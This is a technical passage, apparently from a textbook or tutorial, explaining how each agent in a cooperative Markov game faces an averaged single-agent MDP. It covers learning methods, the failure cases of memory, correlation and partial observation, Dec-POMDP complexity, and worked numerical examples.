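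Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) study such history-dependent policies in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*. A mediator privately recommends a complete policy to each player before play begins, and no player should gain by deviating from it, even with a plan that depends on the history. The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently. Given one player's recommended policy, the others' actions therefore remain independent across states, so that player faces an ordinary MDP, where a deviation that uses memory can gain no more than the best memoryless deviation.

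### The agent's action value

The averaged action value $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ is the expected return when agent $i$ takes $a_i$ once and follows $\pi_i$ afterwards, while the others follow $\pi_{-i}$ throughout. It is a weighted average of the joint action values under the current joint policy:

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a_i,a_{-i})$$

Each joint action value is $r + \gamma \sum_{s'} P\, V^\pi(s')$, so averaging over the other agents gives $\bar r_i + \gamma \sum_{s'} \bar P_i\, V^\pi(s')$. Because $V^\pi = \bar V_i$, this is the action value in the per-agent MDP. Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, state the equalities for both values and action values in games with a fixed number of steps, where the dynamics may differ from step to step.

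When agent 1 always plays 1 against the half-random partner, the joint action (1,1) in state 0 leads to state 1 and has value $0.9 \times 1.897 \approx 1.707$. The joint action (1,0) stays in state 0 and has value $0.9 \times 1.552 \approx 1.397$. Their average is 1.552, the value computed above. In state 1, the two joint actions have values 2.397 and 1.397, which average to 1.897.

Both the weights and the joint action values must be computed from the partner's actual policy. The value of 1.707 for (1,1), for example, already includes the effect of the partner's future coin tosses.

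### Why averaging the joint optimum fails

Averaging the team's optimal joint table $Q^*(s,a)$ over the partner's action probabilities can overstate the value of an agent's action. In state 0, (1,1) has optimal value 4.74 and (1,0) has 4.26, so the average for action 1 is $0.5 \times 4.74 + 0.5 \times 4.26 = 4.50$, but its true value is 1.55.

| State | Agent 1's action | Best value with this partner | Average of the joint optimum |
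|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.55 | 4.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | 4.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.90 | 4.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.40 | 4.26 |

The value 4.50 is the expected return if the partner tosses a coin now and plays perfectly from the next step on. The optimality equation for $Q^*$ takes a maximum over the next joint action, which includes the partner's action. Agent 1 cannot choose its partner's action, and the partner will toss the coin again, so 4.50 is not the expected return in agent 1's actual problem. Boutilier's state games had a similar weakness, since their payoffs were calculated on the assumption that the agents would coordinate in every later state.

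In the table, both columns rank action 1 above action 0, so the mistake would do no harm. It would do harm if agent 1 could also quit in state 0, ending the game and giving the team a reward of 3. The planner would never quit, because 3 is less than 4.74, so the other entries of $Q^*$ would stay the same. An agent that averages $Q^*$ compares 4.50 with 3 and keeps playing, which earns it 1.55 with this partner. In the correct per-agent MDP, the agent should quit at once. Even if it planned to quit the next time it was in state 0, playing 1 first would be worth $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 3.2 + 0.5 \times 3) = 2.79$, which is less than 3. Here $3.2 = 0.5 + 0.9 \times 3$ is the value of state 1.

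Averaging the optimal $Q^*$ over the other agents' actions can overestimate the value of agent $i$'s action but never underestimate it. For every joint policy $\pi$, $Q^*(s,a) \ge Q^\pi(s,a)$, and averaging with non-negative weights preserves the inequality. The average is exact if the other agents already play their part of a team optimum, because agent $i$ can then achieve the optimal future return through its own actions alone.

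### Each observed transition is a sample from the average

The sums in $\bar P_i$ and $\bar r_i$ have one term for every combination of the others' actions. With seven agents and six actions each, there are $6^6 = 46{,}656$ terms for each action of agent 1 in each state. A planner may have to compute these sums, which requires the others' policies, but a learner needs neither the sums nor the policies.

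In one step, agent $i$ takes $a_i$ in state $s$, the other agents draw $a_{-i}$ with probability $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$, and the environment draws $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i})$. If agent $i$ records only $s$, $a_i$, the reward and $s'$, it sees each next state with probability $\bar P_i(s' \mid s,a_i)$ and a reward with mean $\bar r_i(s,a_i)$. Agent $i$ doesn't need to compute these averages, because the other agents sample their actions as they act.

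The Q-learning target $r + \gamma \max_{a_i'} Q(s',a_i')$ therefore equals, on average, the right-hand side of the optimality equation for the per-agent MDP. While the other policies stay fixed, Watkins and Dayan's theorem guarantees that agent $i$'s table converges to the optimal action values of the per-agent MDP, under the usual conditions on exploration and step sizes. With the half-random partner, these values are 1.55 and 1.40 in state 0 and 1.90 and 1.40 in state 1.

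The number of terms in the sum does not affect how precisely the agent can estimate a probability. After 100 tries of action 1 in state 0, agent 1 will have moved to state 1 about 50 times, and its estimate of the probability 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05. A probability of 0.5 that came from averaging 46,656 terms would take as many tries to estimate as precisely. More teammates can still slow learning by making success rarer. If a reward required six teammates to play 1 at once, and each independently did so half the time, agent 1 would receive it on average once in 64 tries.

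Several learning methods rely on this. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) studies agents that see only the states, their own actions and their own rewards, and notes that such an agent can be "completely oblivious" to the others. In the algorithm from *Gradient play in stochastic games*, each agent uses the same kind of data to estimate a model of its averaged MDP and evaluate its current policy in it. For a class of games that includes all shared-reward games, the paper's bound on the number of samples needed to get close to a Nash equilibrium grows linearly, not exponentially, with the number of agents.

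Any single-agent method can also compute a best response. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) concerns a family of algorithms that build a collection of policies by repeatedly computing best responses to mixtures of the existing ones. For each best response, the algorithm fixes the opponents, treats their behaviour as part of the environment and solves the resulting MDP. The paper explains this step with value iteration, but in practice such algorithms usually train neural networks on sampled play.

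### Policy gradients and the averaged advantage

Many methods skip the table of optimal values and adjust the policy directly. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of agent $i$'s policy and $J$ the team's expected return. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the share of discounted time that the team spends in state $s$:

$$d^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

The advantage $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$ measures how much better the joint action $a$ is than following the current joint policy. The policy gradient theorem then gives

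$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\; a \sim \pi}\big[\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi(a \mid s)\; A^\pi(s,a) \,\big].$$

For a product policy, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$ is the sum of the agents' separate terms $\log \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$. If the agents do not share parameters, only agent $i$'s term depends on $\theta_i$, and that term does not involve $a_{-i}$. We can therefore average the advantage over the others' actions first:

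$$\bar A_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, A^\pi(s,a_i,a_{-i}) = \bar Q_i(s,a_i) - V^\pi(s)$$

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\; a_i \sim \pi_i}\big[\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\; \bar A_i(s,a_i) \,\big]$$

The last line is the ordinary policy gradient of the per-agent MDP. At the current joint policy, it is also agent $i$'s part of the gradient of the team's return, because every $\pi_i$ has the same value in both models.

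Suppose both agents in the two-state game play 1 with probability 0.5. The values are now $V(0) \approx 0.459$ and $V(1) \approx 0.663$. In state 0, agent 1's averaged action values are 0.505 for action 1 and 0.413 for action 0, so the averaged advantages are about $+0.046$ and $-0.046$. In state 1, they are $+0.25$ and $-0.25$.

If the parameters are the action probabilities themselves, the derivative has a simple form, given in *Gradient play in stochastic games*:

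$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi_i(a_i \mid s)} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d^\pi(s)\; \bar Q_i(s,a_i)$$

Starting from state 0, the team spends a discounted share of 0.816 of its time there and 0.184 in state 1. Shifting probability from action 0 to action 1 therefore raises the return at a rate of $10 \times 0.816 \times 0.092 \approx 0.75$ in state 0 and $10 \times 0.184 \times 0.5 \approx 0.92$ in state 1. The rate is higher in state 1, although the team spends less time there, because the choice of action matters much more in that state.

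Some algorithms use averaged action values to reweight the whole policy. Zhang, Balim and Li (2026), in *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that runs the current joint policy for a while, estimates $\bar Q_i$ for each agent from the collected transitions and then updates

$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid s) \propto \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\, \bar Q_i(s,a_i)\Big),$$

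where $\eta$ is a learning rate. If $\eta/(1-\gamma) = 1$, agent 1's probability of playing 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.62 in state 1, but only to 0.52 in state 0.

The gradient describes small changes. For a change of any size in agent $i$'s policy, with the others fixed, Etesami adapts a standard result, the performance difference lemma. In terms of rewards, it says

$$V^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})} - V^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s d^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s) \sum_{a_i} \pi_i'(a_i \mid s)\, \bar A_i(s,a_i).$$

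The gain from changing policy is calculated from the old policy's advantages and the new policy's state shares. Suppose agent 1 switches from tossing a coin to always playing 1, while its partner keeps tossing. The new state shares are 0.690 and 0.310, so the gain is $10 \times (0.690 \times 0.046 + 0.310 \times 0.25) \approx 1.09$. This matches the difference between the values of state 0 under the new and old policies, $1.55 - 0.46$.

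The averaged advantage also gives a test for best responses. Etesami shows, for costs, that a policy is a best response exactly when no action has an averaged advantage better than zero and every action the policy uses has an averaged advantage of zero. When agent 1 always plays action 1 against the half-random partner, action 0 has an averaged advantage of $-0.16$ in state 0 and $-0.50$ in state 1, and action 1 has zero in both, so the policy is a best response. If agent 1 tosses a coin instead, its policy is not a best response, because action 1 has a positive averaged advantage in both states.

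### What the average leaves out

When both agents toss coins, the joint action (1,1) in state 1 has an advantage of 0.75, and the other three joint actions have $-0.25$. The averaged advantage of agent 1's action 1 is 0.25, halfway between 0.75 and $-0.25$. If agent 1 plays 1 and receives nothing, its data do not show that the partner's 0 caused the failure. The average measures how good agent 1's action is with this partner, but does not show which of the partner's actions makes it good or bad.

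*Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the averaged gradient as a coarse-grained signal. In the paper's model, each agent sees only its own local state, so the gradient averages over the other agents' states as well as their actions.

This loss can hide what the team could achieve. Compare the two-state game, with a partner that plays each action with probability 0.5, to a second game in which the partner's action has no effect. In the second game, agent 1's action 1 leads from state 0 to state 1 with probability 0.5, and in state 1 it earns the reward of 1 with probability 0.5. The two per-agent MDPs are identical, including the distribution of individual rewards, so agent 1 cannot work out which game it is in from any amount of data on states, its own actions and rewards. But the team could earn 4.74 from state 0 in the first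 game if the partner stopped acting at random, while the most any joint policy can earn in the second is 1.55. If agent 1 could also see its partner's actions, it could soon distinguish the games, because in the first game action 1 fails only when the partner plays 0.

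## The assumptions behind the average

The per-agent MDP describes agent $i$'s problem exactly because the weights $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ contain everything that matters about the other agents. This depends on four premises:

- the other agents' policies stay fixed
- each of them chooses its action from the current state alone
- the agents randomise independently of one another, given the state
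- every agent sees the full state.

Partners that learn violate the assumption that policies are fixed, and their effects need separate treatment. In the cases that follow, every partner follows a fixed policy, but one of the other assumptions fails. The usual fix is to add the missing information to the state, but this makes the state larger, and sometimes the agent cannot observe what was added.

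### Partners with a memory

Suppose two agents repeat the left/right game forever, with a reward of 1 for each match and $\gamma = 0.9$. Agent 2 tosses a coin at the first step and afterwards copies agent 1's previous move. Its rule never changes, but the rule is not a function of the state, because it depends on agent 1's previous move and the game has only one state.

If agent 1 plays left at random 90% of the time, agent 2 also plays left 90% of the time, so agent 1 earns an average of 0.9 from left and 0.1 from right. If agent 1 plays left only 10% of the time, the two figures swap. The average reward of an action therefore depends on how often agent 1 itself takes that action, which cannot happen in an MDP. The average of 0.1 for right is also far below what agent 1 would earn by switching to right for good. It may miss one reward, but then it earns 1 at every step.

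Adding agent 1's last move to the state solves the problem. Agent 2's action now depends only on the current state, so the averaging works as before. Repeating the last move earns 1, and switching earns 0 and changes the state. The optimal values are 10 for repeating and $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ for switching.

With this partner, agent 1 does not need the extra state, because "always left" is already optimal. Suppose instead that agent 2 plays the opposite of agent 1's last move. If agent 1 plays left with a fixed probability $p$, the agents match with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.5, so the return is at most 5. If agent 1 remembers its last move and switches every time, the agents match at every step after the first, and the return is $0.5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.5$. Memory could not raise the best possible return if agent 1 faced an MDP.

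A partner that reacts to the last $k$ moves of agent 1 needs $2^k$ such states, and one that uses the entire history needs more at every step. *Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) limits this growth by giving each partner a finite-state controller, an automaton with a fixed number of nodes. The current node determines the action, and the next observation determines the next node. The copying partner needs one node for "left", one for "right" and one to start in. If we add the partner's node to the state in place of the history, the number of states stays finite however long the game lasts.

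Memory can also matter when the partner has none. Suppose agent 2 always plays left or always plays right, and agent 1 considers both equally likely. Averaging separately at each step treats agent 2 as playing left with probability 0.5 every time, so it gives both actions a reward of 0.5 and predicts a return of 5. But agent 2's action never changes, so an agent that remembers the first result can match it from then on and earn an expected 9.5.

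In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), Knott, Carroll and colleagues treat the partner's policy as a hidden part of the state, even when both agents can see everything in the physical environment. They tested agents in a version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup together. In one test the partner stands still, as if the player had left the keyboard. A single frame does not show whether the partner is moving, so the agent must remember earlier frames to recognize that it should take over the partner's tasks. None of the agents they trained with deep reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests as a whole.

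### Randomness that the agents share

Suppose the agents play the left/right game once. Before they move, both see the same coin flip, and each goes left on heads and right on tails. They always match, but as with the planner's coin in the crate problem, their joint policy is not a product policy.

The law of total probability still holds here, with the conditional probabilities $\Pr(a_2 \mid a_1)$ as weights. Agent 2 goes left whenever agent 1 does, so the predicted reward for left is 1. But if agent 1 stops looking at the coin and always goes left, while agent 2 still follows the coin, they match half the time and the average reward for left is only 0.5.

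The prediction of 1 comes from *conditioning* on agent 1's action, which means averaging the reward over the cases where agent 1 happened to go left. To choose an action, agent 1 needs the effect of *intervening*, which means setting its action regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. In causal inference, the corresponding weights are $\Pr(a_{-i} \mid s, \mathrm{do}(a_i))$. If the agents act simultaneously and randomise independently, conditioning and intervening give the same weights, so the derivation of the per-agent MDP did not have to distinguish them.

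The two can differ or agree when the agents' actions are correlated, depending on the reason for the correlation. Suppose agent 1 has so far gone left half the time:

| How agent 2 chooses | Matches so far | Matches if agent 1 always goes left |
|---|---|---|
| It tosses its own coin | half | half |
| It follows the coin that agent 1 also followed | all | half |
| It sees agent 1's current move and copies it | all | all |

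You cannot tell from a record of actions and rewards whether the agents followed the shared coin or the partner copied within the step. An agent that learns from a record of the coin-following team would value both actions at 1 and, because they tie, might settle on always going left. If it instead explored using private random numbers, its choices would be independent of the coin, and it would correctly measure 0.5 for each action.

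If agent 1 can see the coin, we can fix this by including the coin in the state, since the agents' choices are independent given the coin. On heads, left earns 1 and right earns 0; on tails, the rewards are reversed. If the game repeats with a new toss at each step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted return is 10 if agent 1 follows the coin and 5 if it ignores it. An agent may condition on anything it sees before it acts, such as a coin or a private recommendation, but it must not treat its own choice as evidence about the coin.

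Software agents can coordinate their random choices by using the same sequence of pseudo-random numbers. You et al. describe an earlier planning algorithm, Dec-BPI, that gives the agents a shared source of randomness, called a "correlation device", and optimises it along with their controllers.

### Agents that see only part of the state

Xuan, Lesser and Zilberstein (2000), in *Communication in Multi-agent Markov Decision Processes*, consider two robots that try to meet on a grid of 16 cells. Each robot knows its own cell but not the other's. If they tell each other their positions at every step, both know the full state and can solve the problem as a standard MDP. But each message carries a penalty, so they may do better to agree on a meeting place and send a message only when one of them slips off course. Between messages, each robot acts on incomplete information.

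The general model for such teams is the decentralised partially observable MDP, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by adding two things to the states, joint actions, transitions and shared reward of a team:

- a finite set $\Omega_i$ of observations for each agent $i$
- the probabilities $O(o_1, \dots, o_n \mid a, s')$ of the agents' observations after the joint action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

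Agent $i$ must choose its action based on its own history $h_i$, the list of its past observations and actions. The latest observation may not be enough, since an earlier one may give more information about the state.

A single agent with this problem faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP). It can summarise its history as a *belief*, the probability of each state given everything it has seen, and update the belief with Bayes' rule after each observation. The agent can act optimally using only this belief, without keeping its whole history.

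In a team, an agent needs more than a belief about the state to choose its action. Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, use an example with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other riches. Each of two agents can listen or open a door. When both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. The shared reward is 20 if they open the safe door together, −50 if they open the tiger's door together, and −100 if they open different doors. If one listens while the other opens a door, the reward is 9 for the safe door and −101 for the tiger's.

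Suppose both have listened once and agent 1 heard the tiger on the left. Agent 1 knows that agent 2 will now open the door on the side where it did not hear the tiger. Agent 1 considers opening the right door:

| Tiger | Agent 2 heard it | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.7225 | 20 |
| left | right | 0.1275 | −100 |
| right | left | 0.0225 | −50 |
| right | right | 0.1275 | −100 |

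Opening the right door has an expected reward of about −12.2. Listening again has an expected reward of −7.5 in this step, so it is the better choice. To calculate these figures, agent 1 needs the joint probabilities of where the tiger is and what agent 2 heard. If it instead multiplied the separate probabilities that the tiger is on the left (0.85) and that agent 2 heard it there (0.745), as though the two events were independent, it would get −18.4 for opening the right door.

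### A hidden state that contains the others' histories

Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, turn this into a general construction. With the other agents' policies fixed, they define an extended state $(s, h_{-i})$, which consists of the true state and the histories of all the other agents. When agent $i$ takes action $a_i$, the others act on their histories, the environment moves to $s'$, and the others receive observations $o'_{-i}$. The probability of this is

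$$\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\; P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})\; O(o'_{-i} \mid a, s').$$

The new extended state contains $s'$ and the old histories, with $a_{-i}$ and $o'_{-i}$ added. The averaged reward keeps its earlier form:

$$\bar r_i(s, h_{-i}, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h_{-i})\; r(s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The extended state has the Markov property because it determines the probabilities of the others' actions. But agent $i$ cannot see it, so the per-agent problem is now a POMDP rather than an MDP. Agent $i$ has to keep a belief over state-history pairs, as in the tiger example, and average $\bar r_i$ over that belief.

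This construction lets the partners use their histories in any way. Oliehoek and colleagues note that a partner's policy could even be a learning algorithm such as Q-learning, since such an algorithm is a fixed rule for turning experience into actions. The hidden state would then have to include everything the partner has learned from.

The number of hidden histories grows quickly. A teammate with two possible observations at each step has $2^5 = 32$ possible observation histories after five steps, so three such teammates have $32^3 = 32{,}768$ joint histories. After ten steps they have more than a billion. Each joint history can occur with any state consistent with it, and if the teammates act at random, their past actions add more possibilities.

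Nair and colleagues compute a best response by working backwards from the last step over the beliefs the agent can reach. Their algorithm does this for one agent at a time, with the others fixed, until no agent can improve. On the tiger problem, it took 1.4 seconds for six steps and 30 seconds for seven, on a computer of the time. A version that instead tried every policy of the agent took 318 seconds for only three steps.

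With finite-state controllers, the nodes take the place of the histories. Three teammates with four nodes each have only $4^3 = 64$ combinations of nodes, however long the task runs. You et al. also add agent $i$'s latest observation to the extended state, because it may be correlated with the observations that moved the other controllers to their new nodes. The nodes do not record those observations. The result is a finite POMDP that describes the agent's problem exactly, even when the task never ends.

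### How hard the team's problem becomes

Solving a POMDP for one agent is already hard, but finding good policies for the entire team is harder still. Bernstein and colleagues asked how hard it is to decide whether a team can reach a given total reward in a limited number of steps, fewer than the number of states. Their paper compares these cases:

| Model | What the agents observe | Complexity |
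|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent sees the state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One agent sees part of it | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP, three or more agents | Their combined observations reveal the state | NEXP-complete |
| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | Even their combined observations may not | NEXP-complete |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE is the class that it can solve with polynomial memory. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. The complete problems are the hardest in each class. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for NEXP-complete problems, and Bernstein and colleagues expect any algorithm to need doubly exponential time in the worst case. If the number of steps has no limit, no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP exactly.

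The proof translates a tiling puzzle into a problem for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can fill a large square grid so that all neighbouring tiles are compatible. In the team version, the environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile type for its cell. The team receives 0 if the two answers could belong to the same valid tiling and −1 otherwise. For example, the agents must give the same answer if they saw the same cell, and compatible answers if they saw neighbouring cells.

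Neither agent knows which cell the other saw, so they are certain to avoid the penalty only if both use the same complete, valid tiling. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the problem has a short description and the game takes about 40 steps, but each agent's policy has to contain an answer for more than a million cells.

The puzzle also shows why it helps to hold the other agent fixed. Finding two tilings that work together is hard, but if agent 2 already has a tiling, agent 1 can find its best answer for each cell separately by checking agent 2's tiles in that cell and the neighbouring ones.

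Some teams avoid this complexity because of their structure. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) considers Dec-MDPs in which no agent affects another's local state or observations, so the agents interact only through the reward. The decision problem is then NP-complete. Each agent can choose its action based on its current local state alone, so its policy is short enough to write down and check efficiently.

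### Influence-based abstraction

An agent often doesn't need to know everything its partners have seen. Oliehoek and colleagues give the example of a waiter who needs to know when the food will be ready but not how the cook prepares it. Their method, influence-based abstraction, gives agent $i$ a smaller model with a local state $x$, which contains everything that directly affects its own rewards and observations. The rest of the world reaches this local state only through certain variables $u$, called the influence sources. The method averages over them:

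$$\Pr(x' \mid x, D, a_i) = \sum_u \Pr(x' \mid x, a_i, u)\; I(u \mid D)$$

Here $D$ is the part of the local history that helps predict $u$, and $I(u \mid D)$ is the *influence*, the probability of each value of $u$ given $D$. This is the same average over the other agents' actions as before, restricted to what directly affects agent $i$'s local state. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the smaller model gives an exact best response.

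In one example, a rover drives to a goal on Mars, and a satellite can help by sending it a route plan. The satellite's battery level and observations matter to the rover only because they affect whether the satellite sends the plan. The rover must remember whether the plan has arrived and, if so, when. A long wait without a plan may mean that the satellite is short of power.

Suppose there are 100 locations, 10 battery levels and 10 possible satellite observations. At step 5, the model with full histories has 6.4 billion extended states, while the local model has only 700. Calculating the influence still requires tracking about 32 million combinations of battery level and satellite history. This calculation also takes less work if the satellite uses a small finite-state controller.

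The abstraction helps less when the agents interact more closely. In another example, two robots search a house for an object. To predict where the other robot is, each robot may need its own entire path and the object's past positions. With 20 rooms, a direct version of the local model has 512 million states at step 2, compared with 410 million in the model with full histories. The local model shrinks to 1,280 states if the object stays still and the robot starts in a known room, can move in four directions and never fails to move as intended.

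A neural network can estimate the influence when it is impractical to compute exactly. Suau, He and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, do this for traffic lights, with one agent at each junction. A simulator of the whole city provides training data, and the network learns to use a junction's own history to predict the traffic entering it. The agent can then train in a fast simulator of that junction alone.

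Suau and colleagues also bound the error that an inaccurate influence causes. If two influence distributions differ by at most $\xi$, measured as an expected sum of absolute differences, the agent's action values differ by at most

$$R_{\max}\,\frac{k(k+1)}{2}\,\xi,$$

where $k$ is the number of steps left and $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward. With ten steps left, rewards of at most 1 and $\xi = 0.01$, the bound is 0.55. If the best action always leads the next best by more than twice the error, the agent's optimal policy doesn't change. The same bound applies if a partner has changed its policy slightly since the network's training, so the premise of fixed policies can fail a little without harm. But the bound grows with the square of the number of steps, so it says little about long tasks.

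### A zero gradient without a best response

Partial observation also affects agents that learn by following a policy gradient. If every agent sees the full state, every policy gives each action positive probability, and the team keeps visiting every state, then a zero gradient means that all averaged advantages are zero. The joint policy is then a Nash equilibrium, by the earlier test for best responses.

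Zhang and colleagues, in their paper on networked teams, give an example in which this fails. Agent 2 has three local states, *L*, *M* and *R*, and no choice of action. Agent 1 chooses between the actions $\ell$ and $r$ but always sees the same thing, so its policy is a single number $p$, the probability of $\ell$. Its action moves agent 2's state as follows:

| Agent 2's state | After $\ell$ | After $r$ | Reward |
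|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | *L* | *M* | 1 |
| *M* | *L* | *R* | 0 |
| *R* | *M* | *R* | 1 |

The team wants the highest average reward per step in the long run, which is the share of time that agent 2 spends outside *M*:

$$J(p) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{-1}$$

At $p = 0.5$ the average reward is $2/3$, and the gradient is zero. But at $p = 0.25$ the average reward would be $10/13 \approx 0.77$, so agent 1's policy at $p = 0.5$ is not a best response. It is the worst choice, because the two fractions in the formula add up to at least 2 and equal 2 only at $p = 0.5$. If agent 1 always plays $r$, agent 2 ends up in *R* and stays there, and the team earns 1 at every step.

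The gradient vanishes because agent 1 cannot distinguish the three states. Action $\ell$ has an advantage of $+1/3$ in *L*, 0 in *M* and $-1/3$ in *R*. At $p = 0.5$ the team spends equal time in each state, so the advantages cancel. If agent 1 could see agent 2's state, it would learn to play $\ell$ in *L* and $r$ in *R*. Agent 2 never makes a decision in this example, so this is not a coordination problem. Exact action values would not help, because agent 1 would still have to use the same probabilities in all three states.

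### What agents learn in practice

An agent with partial observations needs to infer what its partners have seen and will do. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, tested whether successful teams learn to do this, using a prediction game for four agents. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts the actions of the other three. It sees only what its two neighbours did at the previous step. All four share a reward for accurate predictions.

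Tessera and colleagues trained some agents with recurrent networks, which have a memory, and others with feed-forward networks, which do not. They also trained "blind" versions of both, which received no observations. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow fixed rules.

| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
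| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did almost as well as the others because the team had settled on simple patterns of action that every agent could predict without observing anything. Measurements of the networks confirmed that even the agents with observations and memory made little use of either when choosing actions. When two partners stopped following the pattern, all four versions lost about half their score. A high score with familiar partners is therefore weak evidence that an agent can infer hidden information about its partners.

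The same networks can learn to make such inferences if the task requires it. Tessera and colleagues trained new agents alongside two fixed partners that cycle through actions, repeating each for a set number of steps. The partners start each episode at a random point in the cycle, so the agents cannot agree on a convention in advance. The recurrent agents learned to predict the partners, the feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed.

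We would expect this from the extended state. Suppose a partner repeats each action three times. An agent that sees only the partner's last action knows that the next one will be the same with probability $2/3$, while an agent that has counted the repetitions knows exactly when the action will change. The count is part of the partner's internal state, and an agent with memory can recover it.

Memory helps more in some standard tests of cooperative learning than in others. Tessera and colleagues found that feed-forward agents nearly matched recurrent ones in the two-player card game Hanabi and did better at controlling simulated robots. The recurrent agents did much better in battles modelled on StarCraft, with random starting positions and limited sight.

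### Averaging without a shared reward

None of the four premises involves the reward. If each agent has its own reward function, the averaged transitions $\bar P_i$ stay the same, and agent $i$ averages its own reward $r_i$ with the same weights. The proof that both models give the same value still works, with agent $i$'s own value $V_i^\pi$ in place of the team's. The same is true under partial observation. Oliehoek and colleagues develop both the extended state and influence-based abstraction for agents with separate rewards, and treat the Dec-POMDP as the special case in which the rewards are equal.

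Suppose robot 2 is again the saboteur, which earns 10 for each failed pull, and each robot grips low with probability 0.8. Robot 1's averaged rewards are still 7.4 for gripping low and 2.6 for gripping high. The saboteur's are 2.6 for gripping low and 7.4 for gripping high, because the pull fails with probability 0.26 when it grips low and 0.74 when it grips high. Each robot can solve its well-defined per-agent MDP by the usual methods. But the saboteur's best response lowers robot 1's return, which a teammate's best response could never do.

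## What solving the per-agent problem gives the team

If only one agent can change its policy, solving its per-agent MDP gives the team the best return available with the other agents' current policies. If the other agents can change too, the agents can take turns solving their per-agent MDPs, but the team may not reach its optimum.

### Improving in turns

Suppose agent $i$ replaces its policy $\pi_i$ with a best response $\pi_i'$, and the others keep theirs. Write $\bar V_i^{\pi_i}$ for the value of $\pi_i$ in the per-agent MDP. Then in every state $s$

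$$V^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s) = \bar V_i^{\pi_i'}(s) \;\ge\; \bar V_i^{\pi_i}(s) = V^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s).$$

Both equalities hold because a policy has the same value in the two models. The inequality holds because an optimal policy of an MDP is at least as good as any other policy from every state. Since the reward is shared, $V$ is also each teammate's value, so no teammate is worse off when agent $i$ improves its policy.

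If a new policy for agent $i$ is at least as good as its current one in the per-agent MDP, it is also at least as good for the team, so agent $i$ doesn't have to find a best response.

Agents with deterministic policies can take turns improving them. On its turn, an agent switches to a deterministic best response only if this raises the value in at least one state. Since a best response doesn't lower the value in any state, the team can never return to an earlier joint policy. There are only $\prod_i |A_i|^{|S|}$ deterministic joint policies, so the switching must end. At that point, no agent has a better deterministic policy. No agent has a better randomised policy either, because every finite MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, so the joint policy is a Nash equilibrium.

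The two-state game has 16 deterministic joint policies. Six of them are Nash equilibria, whichever state the game starts in, and only one is the team optimum:

- Both agents always play 1, which is worth 4.74 from state 0.
- Both play 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Neither can leave state 0 alone, so the team earns nothing if it starts there.
- Both play 0 in state 1. Neither can earn the reward alone, so their actions in state 0 make no difference. This gives four equilibria, all worth zero.

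How an agent breaks ties can decide which equilibrium the team reaches. Suppose agent 2 plays 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1. Agent 1's best response is to play 1 in state 1, but in state 0 its two actions are equally good. If it picks 0 there, the team is stuck in the second kind of equilibrium. If it picks 1, agent 2 gains by switching to 1 in state 0 too, and the team reaches its optimum.

The agents can also improve at the same time by taking small policy gradient steps, because each agent's gradient is its part of the gradient of the team's return. The proof above does not cover large simultaneous changes.

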